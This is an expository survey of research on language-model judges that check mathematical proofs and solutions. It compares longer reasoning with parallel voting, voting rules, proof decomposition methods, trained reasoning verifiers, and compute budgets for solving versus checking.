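Many language models have an effort setting that changes how long they reason without changing their weights. If checking is a long serial task, judges should improve at higher effort, and parallel votes at low effort should not match that improvement. An experiment with difficult mathematical proofs found this pattern. Later work with the same proofs suggests that the voting rule and the division of the work explain at least part of the pattern.

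### The Hard2Verify benchmark

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote step-by-step solutions. The benchmark contains 200 of these solutions, with 1,860 steps. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling the steps, with the official solutions for reference, and marked 1,080 correct and 780 wrong. A step counts as wrong if it is false, lacks enough justification or builds on an earlier mistake.

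The 29 judges in the study received the problem and the complete written solution, and most labeled all the steps in a single response. Pandit and colleagues summarized each judge's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) in two ways. Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the two rates. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

A judge that accepts every step has a balanced accuracy of 50% but a balanced F1 of zero.

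GPT-5 had the highest step-level balanced F1, at 85.8. Llama 3.3 70B scored 18.4 and had a balanced accuracy of 54.3, which together imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only about 10% of the wrong ones. Most weak judges also failed by accepting nearly everything. The judges ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need some of that ability to find errors.

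Even the expert labels contain mistakes. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, re-examined the solutions and reclassified five of the 42 that had counted as fully correct. One of the five included the false claim that when a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, every cut must run all the way across. A counterexample is a square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half then cut vertically. The original reviewers missed the error, although the counterexample is easy to check.

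### Solving and checking the same proofs

Pandit and colleagues also had the three solvers judge their own solutions. For each problem, they compared the share of steps the model got right as a solver with the share it labeled correctly as a judge. The judging share was higher on all but a few problems, and they concluded that verifying a solution tends to be easier than generating it.

This standard is easy to meet. If a judge accepts every step, the share of steps it labels correctly equals the share that are correct. It does better than that whenever it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. If four of a solution's ten steps are correct, random guessing will label about five correctly. The comparison also leaves out how long each model reasoned in each role, so it can't show whether checking needed less serial computation.

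### Longer reasoning or more votes

Three of the judges have low, medium and high effort settings, and all three did better at high effort. The figures below are step-level balanced F1. GPT-5's low-effort score is calculated from the 12.3% relative improvement that Pandit and colleagues report.

| Judge | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.69 | 70.93 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.46 | 74.64 |
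| GPT-5 | about 76.4 | 85.83 |

Pandit and colleagues then tried to match the high-effort result for gpt-oss-20B with parallel votes. They generated 32 low-effort responses for each solution, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random, and took the majority label for each step. The score hardly changed as the number of votes grew.

They suggest this is because checking steps is "inherently a sequential task". But a checker with the full working can, in principle, test all the steps at the same time. The experiment doesn't show that this fails in practice, because it never assigned different steps to different judges. Each vote and each high-effort response covered a complete solution, which had about nine steps on average.

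The labeling rule makes some labels depend on others, since an error in step 3 can make step 8 wrong. Handling this dependence takes little serial computation, because judges can still test the steps separately and then trace which ones rely on a faulty step.

One of several other possible explanations for the result is that individual steps leave out part of the argument. Pandit and colleagues discarded solutions made up of a few long, dense steps, which removed some of the worst cases. But they describe a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim and proved it for only one input. The judge, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. If filling such gaps takes long reasoning, short votes will fail even though the steps can be checked in parallel.

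A low-effort judge also must divide a short chain of thought among all the steps, so it may barely examine some of them. A high-effort judge can do more work on each step, but separate judges working in parallel could do that extra work too.

Majority voting can also suppress correct but uncommon objections. Suppose each short verdict has a 30% chance of catching a particular error, and the verdicts are independent. A majority of 15 will catch it only 5% of the time. If one rejection is enough to reject a step, 15 verdicts will catch the error 99.5% of the time. This stricter rule also produces more false alarms. If each verdict has a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct step, at least one of the 15 will reject it 37% of the time.

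### How the voting rule changes the result

Nie and colleagues compared several voting rules on the Hard2Verify solutions, using verdicts on whole solutions instead of steps. They wanted fewer wrong proofs to reach human experts without losing the rare correct ones. They therefore measured how many wrong solutions a judge rejects while its false-negative rate, the share of correct solutions it rejects, stays below a limit. With 37 correct solutions, a 5% limit allows one false rejection.

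| Rule, with a 5% false-negative limit | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 54.4% | 66.3% |
| Reject if any of 16 verdicts rejects | 1.8% | 82.9% |
| Reject only if all 16 reject | 33.3% | 50.9% |
| Reject above the best number of rejections | 69.2% | 82.9% |

The figures are averages over repeated random draws of the verdicts. Whenever a fixed rule broke the limit, Nie and colleagues counted it as accepting every solution. The 1.8% therefore means that, with gpt-oss-120B, the rule of rejecting a solution after a single rejecting verdict almost always broke the limit. With gpt-5-mini, the same rule rejected 82.9% of the wrong solutions and none of the correct ones.

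So parallel votes can help on these proofs when the rule for combining them suits the judge. The comparison favors the last row, because Nie and colleagues chose its threshold using the correct labels for the same solutions. Their judges also reasoned at medium effort, so the results don't show whether votes can fully replace high effort.

Adding votes eventually stopped helping. On Putnam100, a set of 108 solutions to Putnam problems, the share of wrong solutions caught went from 41.4% with 16 votes to 39.7% with 64. On a set of research-level proofs, the share stayed at 35.6%.

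One reason is that votes from the same model share mistakes, so adding votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes nearly every time. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues used 100 other correct Putnam solutions to choose a threshold in advance. The threshold implies that at least two of these solutions had been rejected in all 16 votes. If the errors were independent, even a judge that wrongly rejected correct solutions half the time would reject the same one all 16 times in only one of 65,536 cases.

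### Searching for errors in parallel

Nie and colleagues obtained much better results by dividing the work differently. Their method, OSVerify, splits a solution into halves and then quarters, and searches for errors in the whole solution and in each part. Each search has the complete solution as context. A second stage examines each proposed error separately and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It repeats this decision up to 16 times, and OSVerify rejects the solution if any one error is judged this serious in enough of the repetitions.

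On Putnam100, with about 128,000 tokens per solution and a 5% false-negative limit, OSVerify caught 50 of the 58 wrong proofs (86.2%), compared with 24 (41.4%) for voting on whole solutions. Training the second stage raised its catch rate to 94.8%. On Hard2Verify, without that training, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120B caught 84.7%, compared with 69.2% for the best voting threshold, though the token budgets for these two results weren't matched.

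The Putnam100 figures are each method's best within the budget, with thresholds chosen on the test solutions. With thresholds chosen in advance for a 5% limit, OSVerify still caught 77.6%, while voting could reject nothing. For a 10% limit, the figures were 81.0% and 29.3%. All the correct solutions in Putnam100 are official ones, while models wrote all the wrong ones, so a judge could tell them apart partly by style. Hard2Verify avoids this problem because models wrote all its solutions.

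Most of OSVerify's work can run in parallel. For a typical Hard2Verify solution, it makes about six searches and proposes three or four errors, which it can then examine at the same time. But it has to split the solution before searching the parts, and find an error before examining it. Its advantage at an equal number of tokens comes partly from this extra sequential stage and partly from giving each call a narrower task.

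The narrower task of judging a proposed error seems to be easier than judging a whole solution. On the research-level proofs, Nie and colleagues measured how well gpt-oss-120B separated wrong solutions from correct ones, and how well it separated serious errors from minor or imaginary ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the model scored 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors. A stronger model decided which of the proposed errors were serious.

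### Rewriting proofs into separate blocks

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, divide a proof by its logical structure. A model first rewrites the proof as blocks, each stating its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each block separately, assuming the results that block relies on are correct. A final stage decides which objections matter. The whole process runs k times, and the proof fails if any run rejects it.

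A theorem in the paper shows why this could help with long proofs. If each block is short and depends on few others, a longer proof needs more checks but no more text per check. The theorem assumes that the proof is already written in this form. If it isn't, a model has to rewrite it one token at a time, which is itself a long serial task. A solver could avoid this step by writing its proof in blocks from the start.

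On Hard2Verify, Barkallah and colleagues compared the block method with ordinary judging by the same model, GPT-5.4 mini. With eight runs and the one-rejection rule, both found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the block method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

Parallel checking accounts for only part of this improvement. When Barkallah and colleagues rewrote the proof but judged it in a single call, the result was worse than the full method but better than ordinary judging. Clearer writing therefore helped even without separate checks. They also tried grading each original step in its own call, with or without the rest of the solution. Neither version matched the full method, so cutting a proof at its existing steps is less effective than rewriting it into self-contained blocks.

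GPT-5.5 at high effort was also tested on 16 research-level proofs containing 24 errors that expert referees had identified. A single run of the block method found 66% of the errors, and ordinary judging found 54%, with similar rates of false alarms. With more runs, the block method found 71%, but ordinary judging hardly improved. Majority voting can't explain this, because one objection was enough under both methods. Repeated runs of the ordinary judge seem to have found mostly the same errors. However, the methods differ by only a few errors, so this is weak evidence about how much the block method helps.

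### Getting more information from each verdict

A judge can also lose information when it reduces its assessment to a single score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives 60% to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, for example, the result is 4.4. These results are then averaged over repeated evaluations and several criteria.

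They tested this on attempts by AI agents to complete programming and other computer tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Accuracy here means how often a successful attempt received a higher score than a failed attempt at the same task. Three changes improved it:

- Using a scale with 20 levels raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%.
- Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%.
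- Scoring three criteria separately raised it to 78.3%, from between 75.2% and 76.4% for any one of them.

None of these requires a longer chain of thought. The finer scale doesn't require more evaluations either, since it uses probabilities that the model has already computed. In one example, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. A judge using whole scores from 1 to 5 gave a good and a bad attempt the same score in 88 of 100 evaluations, and scored the good one higher in the other 12. Using the probabilities for the same five scores removed the ties, but the judge then scored the good attempt higher 69 times and the bad one higher 31 times. With 20 levels, it scored the good one higher 77 times.

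Repeating the evaluation brought smaller gains as the number of repetitions grew. Kwok and colleagues attribute this to biases that the evaluations share on harder examples. The unanimous mistakes in the Putnam test are consistent with this explanation.

A judge can't find some mistakes from the record of an attempt alone, however long it reasons. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that works out what a task requires, then inspects files and runs programs to test the result. They compared it with LLM-as-a-Verifier on 89 tasks, with five attempts at each and the same underlying model for both judges. Their system received credit for picking a successful attempt on 80 tasks, and LLM-as-a-Verifier on 74.

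This difference may be partly due to the scoring. When attempts tied for first place, the task counted as a success if any of them had succeeded. Sun and colleagues' system ranks attempts using a few broad categories, so it can produce more ties than a judge with continuous scores. Running programs also gives the judge new evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

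### Parallel, sequential and hybrid judging

Aida, Yano and colleagues (2026) tested parallel and sequential reasoning more directly in *推論時スケーリングにおける検証戦略の比較分析*, a Japanese comparison of judging strategies. They used Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters as judges, with thinking mode on and off. They had the judges score answers from 1 to 5 in nine categories, including reasoning, safety and following instructions, and measured how closely the scores correlated with human ones.

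In the parallel strategy, a judge produced up to 16 separate evaluations and took the most common score. In the sequential strategy, it wrote one evaluation and then reconsidered it up to 15 times. Each time, Aida and colleagues deleted the score, added the word "wait" and let the model continue. The hybrid strategy extended several evaluations in this way and then took a vote. The number of evaluations times the length of each could not exceed 16.

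In most settings, parallel judging, in which the model starts a new evaluation each time, agreed with people more closely than sequential judging, in which it continues after reaching a verdict. Longer reasoning in the model's normal thinking mode also tended to improve agreement. Aida and colleagues suggest that a continued evaluation keeps its early assumptions, while separate evaluations approach the answer in different ways.

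To test this, they compressed the evaluations with gzip, a standard program that shortens repeated passages. Compressed length predicted agreement with people better than token count did. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it explained about 80% of the variation in agreement, compared with 58% for token count. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 70% and 61%. This supports the idea that varied reasoning matters more than length, but it is only a correlation. Parallel evaluations contain less repetition, and they may also help because voting reduces random errors.

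The task was also very different from checking an olympiad proof. The judges had a scoring guide and a model answer that deserved full marks, so assessing many of the answers may have taken little serial computation.

### When longer reasoning makes judges worse

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Thirteen of them gave verdicts under a 10-token limit, which leaves almost no room for reasoning, and under an 8,192-token limit. Eight of the 13 were more accurate with the shorter limit on mathematics, while eight did better with the longer limit on general tasks, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. On one set of pronoun questions, Qwen3-4B improved from 71.4% to 94.6% with the longer limit.

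The judges had the correct answer, and in many cases a correct worked solution, so they could often reach a verdict by comparing two numbers. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the serial claim, which predicts that mathematics should need more steps.

Laddha and colleagues also gave the judge different instructions in the two settings. They told it to consider only the final answer for short verdicts and to reason step by step for long ones. The official label depended only on the final answer, so a judge that rejected a solution because of faulty working would be marked wrong if the answer happened to be right. This mismatch may explain some of the apparent harm from reasoning.

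Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a pattern closer to the theory. They had Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters choose the better of two responses, with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little with safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes reduced accuracy. In the failures they examined, the longer reasoning had introduced irrelevant considerations. When the better response was obvious, reasoning used more tokens without changing the choice.

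### What an effort setting isolates

Changing the effort setting keeps a model's weights and knowledge the same, so any improvement in its judging must come from how it used those weights on the task. Comparisons between different models can't establish this, because the better judge may simply have learned more in training.

But raising the effort setting increases total work as well as serial depth. It also lets a judge examine more steps or try a second method, which doesn't necessarily require a long chain of dependent calculations. Low-effort judges in Hard2Verify may also reason before answering, so the experiment compares shorter with longer reasoning rather than one forward pass with many.

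Longer reasoning can also introduce errors unrelated to the depth of the task. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), models solved problems with limits of 500 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. The researchers added "wait" when a model tried to stop early, as Aida and colleagues did with their judges. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that models still lost correct answers at larger limits after the researchers excluded responses that had reached the token limit. For 86% to 94% of the affected questions, only one model lost the correct answer, so the losses seem to depend mainly on how a particular model reasons, not on the questions. A judge's score could similarly stop rising, or fall, before its reasoning is long enough for the task.

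Parallel votes are a useful control only if they use the same total computation as the longer reasoning and are combined by a suitable voting rule. Pandit and colleagues varied the number of votes, not the total number of tokens, and tried only majority voting. Nie and colleagues matched the token budgets but didn't compare effort levels.

A more direct test of the sequential explanation would give each step of a proof to a separate high-effort judge and compare the results with those of one high-effort judge that reads the whole proof. If the separate judges did as well, the steps would not need to be checked in order. A second test could give a judge only the final answers to squaring chains of different lengths, with moduli it can't factor, and measure whether it needs more reasoning for longer chains.

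## Experiments that train judges to reason or weigh checking against solving

Other experiments change a judge's weights instead of its effort setting, training some judges to write out their reasoning and others to give a score in one pass. The reasoning judges usually do better, but they have often been trained on different data, and each verdict uses computation that could have gone toward more attempts at the problem.

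### Generative verifiers

Judges are often used for best-of-N selection, in which a solver writes N solutions, the judge scores each one, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the answer. The standard judge for this is a classifier, which reads a solution in one forward pass and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained judges to answer in words. The simpler version reads the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" in one pass, and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes". The other version first writes a rationale, a step-by-step check of the solution, and then answers the question.

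Both learn by predicting the next token, as language models ordinarily do. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next in a training example, the loss for that token is −log p, and training reduces the total. The examples are checks that end in the right verdict, mixed with correct solutions:

loss = loss on checks + w × loss on correct solutions

The weight w sets how much the solutions count. Including them improved checking on every task, although too many made it worse.

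To score a solution, the reasoning version writes K separate rationales and averages the results:

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K

Here p₁ is the probability of "Yes" after the first rationale, and so on. K was usually 32. Averaging reduces the effect of a mistake in any one rationale and, like other parallel votes, adds almost no serial depth.

One test problem involves two streaming services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution uses $10 as the price of both services together, so its answer is $8 instead of $16. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the reasoning judge gave it 0.0015. Finding the mistake takes one addition and one multiplication, so the classifier probably failed because of what it had learned, not because it had too few layers.

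Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K with a single attempt, and 93.4% when the reasoning judge chose among many attempts. On the harder competition problems in MATH, its score rose from 28% to 44.6%. These gains include the benefit of having many attempts to choose from. On a set of abstract algebra questions, a single attempt was right 37.9% of the time. Choosing among attempts with a classifier raised this to 50%, and choosing with the reasoning judge raised it to 53.5%, so most of the improvement needed no written reasoning.

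Reasoning helped especially on two word puzzles, joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting a list alphabetically. The judges trained on lists of two to four words and were tested on lists of five or six. The reasoning judge did nearly as well as a perfect one, raising the solver's score from 5% to 45.3%. Yet neither puzzle requires a long serial computation. A threshold circuit can sort a list by comparing every pair of words at once and counting how many words come before each. Li and colleagues' addition task is another case where written steps helped a model with such a shallow problem.

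The one-word version did about as well as the classifier, so the form of the output mattered little. Adding rationales mattered much more, but it also gave the judge more to learn from, since the one-pass judges learned only from verdicts. For GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro was given a correct solution and wrote the training rationales. For the word puzzles, a program generated them without errors. A control like Li and colleagues', in which a model learns from the rationales but must answer in one pass, would separate the effect of learning from rationales from the effect of reasoning before the verdict.

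Reasoning without training was not enough either. Gemini 1.0 Pro also served as a judge without being trained for judging. It wrote 32 rationales for each solution but did worse than trained judges built on less capable Gemma models.

### Training on a thousand checks

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a judge called ThinkPRM to check solutions step by step. They asked a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to check solutions whose steps people had already labeled. They kept 1,000 checks that agreed with the human label on every step and were at most 4,096 tokens long. Then they trained several reasoning models to imitate these checks. Training the largest took four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

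The untrained models could already reason at length, so comparing them with ThinkPRM shows what the training added. The figures below are F1 scores, out of 100, on two sets of olympiad-level problems. F1 falls when a judge misses errors or reports errors that aren't there.

| Model | Untrained | ThinkPRM |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 5.0 and 5.4 | 76.3 and 75.7 |
| 14 billion parameters | 72.8 and 67.8 | 87.3 and 85.7 |

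Random guessing would score 39.1 and 32.7. The small untrained model did far worse because more than half of its checks ended without a usable verdict. In some, the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and in others it tried to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Training nearly eliminated these failures.

On the second set, better instructions produced about half as much improvement as training did. When Khalifa and colleagues asked the untrained 14-billion-parameter model to find the first wrong step, its score rose from 67.8 to 76.6. The untrained model's accurate checks were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, while many of its inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000, so much of what the judge learned from training was when to stop.

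Khalifa and colleagues also compared longer checks with parallel ones. In one condition, ThinkPRM checked a solution and then reconsidered its verdict, for two or four rounds in all. In the other, it wrote two or four independent checks and averaged their scores. With the same token budget, the two did about equally well, with the parallel checks slightly ahead in some cases. A single check may already have been long enough for these problems, and reconsidering a verdict may not make the calculation any deeper.

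### Rewarding correct verdicts

Training a judge by imitation requires good examples of checking, while reinforcement learning requires only the right verdicts. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, found an easy way to produce those verdicts by making 22,000 pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. For 17,000 ordinary chatbot requests, a model altered the request slightly and answered the altered version, which gave a plausible response to the wrong question.

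During training, the judge writes five judgments of each pair and earns a point for each correct verdict. The reward does not score the reasoning, so training can reinforce any reasoning that leads to correct verdicts. The trained judges listed criteria, wrote their own reference answers and reconsidered their initial assessments.

On PPE Correctness, where a judge must pick the correct one of two responses, this training raised the accuracy of the reasoning model Qwen3-32B from 66.5% to 76.8%. The model already reasoned before answering, so the gain comes from better reasoning rather than from adding reasoning. The average across five benchmarks rose less, from 77.3 to 80.8.

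In judges built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the reasoning settled at around 500 tokens when they compared two responses and 300 to 400 when they scored one, well below the limit of 4,096. If longer checks had steadily earned more reward, training should have favored them. But a model this size may be unable to make good use of a longer chain, so these lengths don't show how much reasoning the task requires.

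The 70-billion-parameter judge chose correctly in 72.9% of pairs, but it chose correctly with the responses in both orders for only 61.2%. Some of the remaining errors have nothing to do with depth, because swapping two responses doesn't change the calculation needed to compare them.

Parallel votes corrected some of this. A version that scores each response separately was right 65% of the time with one score per response, and 74.8% of the time when it averaged 32 scores per response. Much of that gain probably came from breaking ties. With single scores, 13.7% of pairs tied and were counted as failures. Choosing at random in those pairs would have raised accuracy to about 72%.

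A judge can also hand a long calculation to other software. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges that can run code, and report that these judges beat strong reasoning judges by up to 7.7% when comparing two responses. The length of the chain of thought then no longer limits the serial depth of the check, because a few lines of code can carry out a million squarings.

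### Breadth and depth

Reasoning of the same length can differ in kind. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish breadth, where a judge considers many criteria, from depth, where it examines a few closely. They made training examples of breadth by sampling several rationales for the same comparison and merging their criteria, and examples of depth by having a model solve the task first and then judge the responses against its own solution.

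The judges had 8 billion parameters and were trained on 9,000 examples, then with reinforcement learning on 21,000 more. A mixed version, Mix-GRM, was trained on breadth examples for matters of preference and depth examples for questions with a correct answer. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks after both training stages.

| Style of reasoning learned | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
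| Ordinary | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 72.6 | 78.7 |

The base model was the same throughout, so the differences come from the kind of reasoning. On questions with a correct answer, adding criteria hurt performance, while solving the problem first helped slightly, by 1.3 points over ordinary reasoning. This fits the serial claim to some extent, since a judge that solves the problem first must do at least as much work as a solver. But having an independent answer to compare with may also help for reasons unrelated to depth, just as an answer key does.

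### Reasoning or extra training

Each of these reasoning judges beat a one-pass judge, but in every case something else differed too.

| Reasoning judge | One-pass judge | Scores | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative verifier, college mathematics | Classifier | 56.1 and 53.0 | Learned from rationales; averaged 32 of them |
| ThinkPRM, 14 billion parameters | Classifier from the same base model | Up to 8 points apart | Learned from 1,000 written checks, against 98,000 labeled solutions |
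| J1, 32 billion parameters | DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | 76.8 and 66.7 | Base model and training data |
| Mix-GRM, 8 billion parameters | Skywork-Reward-8B | 79.4 and 76.5 | Base model and training data |

The ThinkPRM comparison is the most informative. ThinkPRM and the classifier started from the same weights, and the classifier was trained on about 90 times as many step labels, so a shortage of labels can't explain why it did worse. But ThinkPRM's training examples came from a larger reasoning model, and a written check contains far more information than a label. The base model had also learned to reason at length before either judge was trained, and the classifier made little use of that ability.

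The last two rows are weaker evidence. The ordinary reasoning judge in the breadth and depth experiment averaged 76.9 after the same two stages of training, hardly more than Skywork-Reward's 76.5. Skywork-Reward beat Mix-GRM on both versions of RewardBench, a general test of judges, but fell well behind on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content. The order reverses at J1's smallest size, where J1 with 8 billion parameters scored 59.2 on PPE Correctness and Armo, a one-pass judge of the same size that had trained on a million pairs, scored 61.2.

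### What a fixed budget can buy

On MATH, the generative verifier matched a classifier's best-of-32 result with about five solutions, 6.4 times fewer. But this comparison doesn't count the rationales written to check those solutions, which number 32 per solution, or about 160 in total.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted them. They measured computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. A model with P parameters uses about 2P of them for each token it writes. When the same model solves and checks, the cost of a solution can serve as the unit. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost

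C = S × (1 + λV)

Their trained judge could write up to 2,048 tokens per check and the solver up to 1,024 per solution, so they set λ to 2.

Suppose a solution takes one unit of compute and a check takes two. Then 60 units are enough for either 60 unchecked solutions, with the answer chosen by majority vote, or 20 solutions with one check each.

If 60% of attempts reach the right answer, a vote over 60 attempts will almost always find it, so checking adds almost nothing. If instead only 30% are right and 40% make the same mistake, then about 18 of 60 attempts will be right and 24 will make the mistake. Voting usually fails in this case, and more attempts make failure more likely. Among 20 attempts, about six will be right and eight will make the mistake. A judge that is correct 80% of the time accepts about five of the six and only one or two of the eight, so a vote among the accepted solutions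 usually succeeds.

More checks per solution use up the budget quickly. A solution with 32 checks uses 65 units, as much as 65 unchecked solutions. With a budget of 65 units, the judge would therefore have only one checked solution and no alternatives to choose from.

On 128 problems from MATH, with Llama-3.1-8B as both solver and trained judge, the judge beat voting when both had the same number of solutions, and it matched voting's accuracy with a quarter as many. Those comparisons leave out the computation used for checking. When it was included, voting was more accurate at low compute budgets, and the judge needed 8 times as much computation as voting to match its accuracy. It needed 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%, or about five problems at most.

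The compute formula helps explain the factor of 128. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. The judge's largest setting, 256 solutions with 32 checks each, takes 16,640 units of compute, 130 times as much as voting over 128 solutions.

Singhi and colleagues found a similar pattern with other models, including one that reasons at length before answering. The judge helped most on hard problems, where its relative improvement over voting reached 30%. They also found that the number of solutions and the number of checks per solution should both grow as powers of the available compute, with the exponent for solutions 1.5 to 2 times as large as the exponent for checks.

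### One-pass scores combined with voting

A one-pass judge uses so little compute that adding one hardly reduces the number of solutions a fixed budget allows. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained such a judge with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on AIME 2025, a difficult high-school math competition. Their solver had 32 billion parameters, as did Heimdall, the reasoning judge they compared with their own.

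| Task for one problem | Average FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Writing 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Scoring all 32 in one pass each | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| One reasoning check of each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ |

Scoring answers in one pass adds 2% to the computation used for solving, while a single round of checking with reasoning more than doubles it. The difference is partly due to the sizes of the judges. The one-pass judge also read only the final write-ups, not the solver's long reasoning.

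Choosing the solution that the one-pass judge scored highest out of 32 gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for choosing the most common answer. The judge did worse because, with many candidates, some wrong solution is likely to get a very high score. Weighted voting combines the two methods by giving each answer the total score of the solutions that reached it, and it raised accuracy to 68.8%. For example, if three solutions give the answer 7 and score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, while two give 12 and score 0.9 and 0.8, then 12 wins by 1.7 to 1.4. A variant that averages the scores and penalizes rare answers reached 69.1%.

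At equal computation, these combined methods beat Heimdall by 6.1% with a budget of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs and by 2.5% with twice that. Heimdall, which did best with two checks per solution, overtook them at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. By the table's figures, that budget covers about 34 solutions with one-pass scores, or eight or nine solutions with two reasoning checks each. By then, generating another solution added little, and choosing more accurately among fewer solutions helped more.

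### When reasoning judges overtake

Voting is limited because it converges on the solver's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) gives an example from the 2024 AIME. Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted one problem 200 times, answering 1 in 124 attempts and giving the correct answer, 601, in only one. When the same model acted as judge, it gave the correct solution an average score of 0.98 and the most common wrong answer no more than 0.36.

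Of the exam's 15 problems, voting among 200 attempts solved four and checking them solved eight. Each attempt could be checked up to 50 times, so a problem could require up to 10,000 checks. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of attempts, without counting the checks. Counting them would probably not have changed which method did better, since voting among 10,000 attempts was, they report, no more accurate on AIME than voting among 50. With only 15 problems and one run, the size of checking's advantage is uncertain.

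Two features of their method also made checking easier. The judge first rewrote each solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas, much as Barkallah and colleagues later did with blocks. When the best solutions had similar scores but different answers, the judge compared them directly, looking for where they diverged and deciding which side was right there. This left the judge less to search, because a disagreement shows where an error may be. On MATH, the comparison raised the number of correct answers from 457 to 467 out of 500, compared with 460 for voting.

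### The value of a check and its minimum cost

These comparisons measure how much a check helps compared with another attempt at the problem, which depends heavily on the solver. Even a perfect judge adds almost nothing to voting when the solver's attempts are usually right, but a mediocre judge can help a great deal when the attempts share a mistake. Checking a given solution takes the same amount of computation in both cases.

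These experiments also don't establish the fewest tokens a check needs. Singhi and colleagues' ratio of 2 comes from token limits they chose after finding that the checks in their training data tended to be longer than the solutions. Heimdall's checks use about one and a half times as many tokens as the solutions because its training led it to reason at that length. A judge trained differently might reach the same accuracy with far fewer tokens, as ThinkPRM did compared with its untrained base model.

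FLOPs measure total work, which is a poor guide to serial depth. With enough processors, generating many solutions in parallel and voting on them takes about as long as generating one. Scoring them in a single pass adds little time, but a reasoning check as long as Heimdall's more than doubles the total. Montgomery and colleagues measured time as well as FLOPs and found that the combined methods did best at budgets below 22.5 minutes. But they used a single graphics processor, on which extra parallel work also takes extra time.

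To find the minimum reasoning needed to check a solution, an experiment would have to hold the solutions and the required accuracy fixed and shorten the judge's reasoning until the judge fell below that accuracy. Even then, the result would be an upper bound, since another judge might need less.

### Learning to check before learning to solve

Competitive programming makes checking especially important, because two correct programs can look entirely different and a simple vote between them is impossible. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained Seed-OSS-36B, a model from ByteDance, to solve contest problems by reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model wrote longer reasoning and solved more problems, and its accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

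accuracy ≈ a + b × log(tokens)

In one version of the experiment, the model learned to check before it learned to solve. It saw about 160,000 candidate programs from earlier training runs and earned a reward for correctly judging whether each would pass its tests. It learned to trace the program's execution, try extreme inputs and look for counterexamples. It still accepted about 96% of correct programs, while the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 89%.

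Training on checking first raised the whole accuracy curve that followed. After training on solving alone, the model levelled off at about 33% accuracy, using around 70,000 tokens per problem. With the checking stage first, it reached about 38% with a similar number of tokens and continued to improve when allowed to write more.

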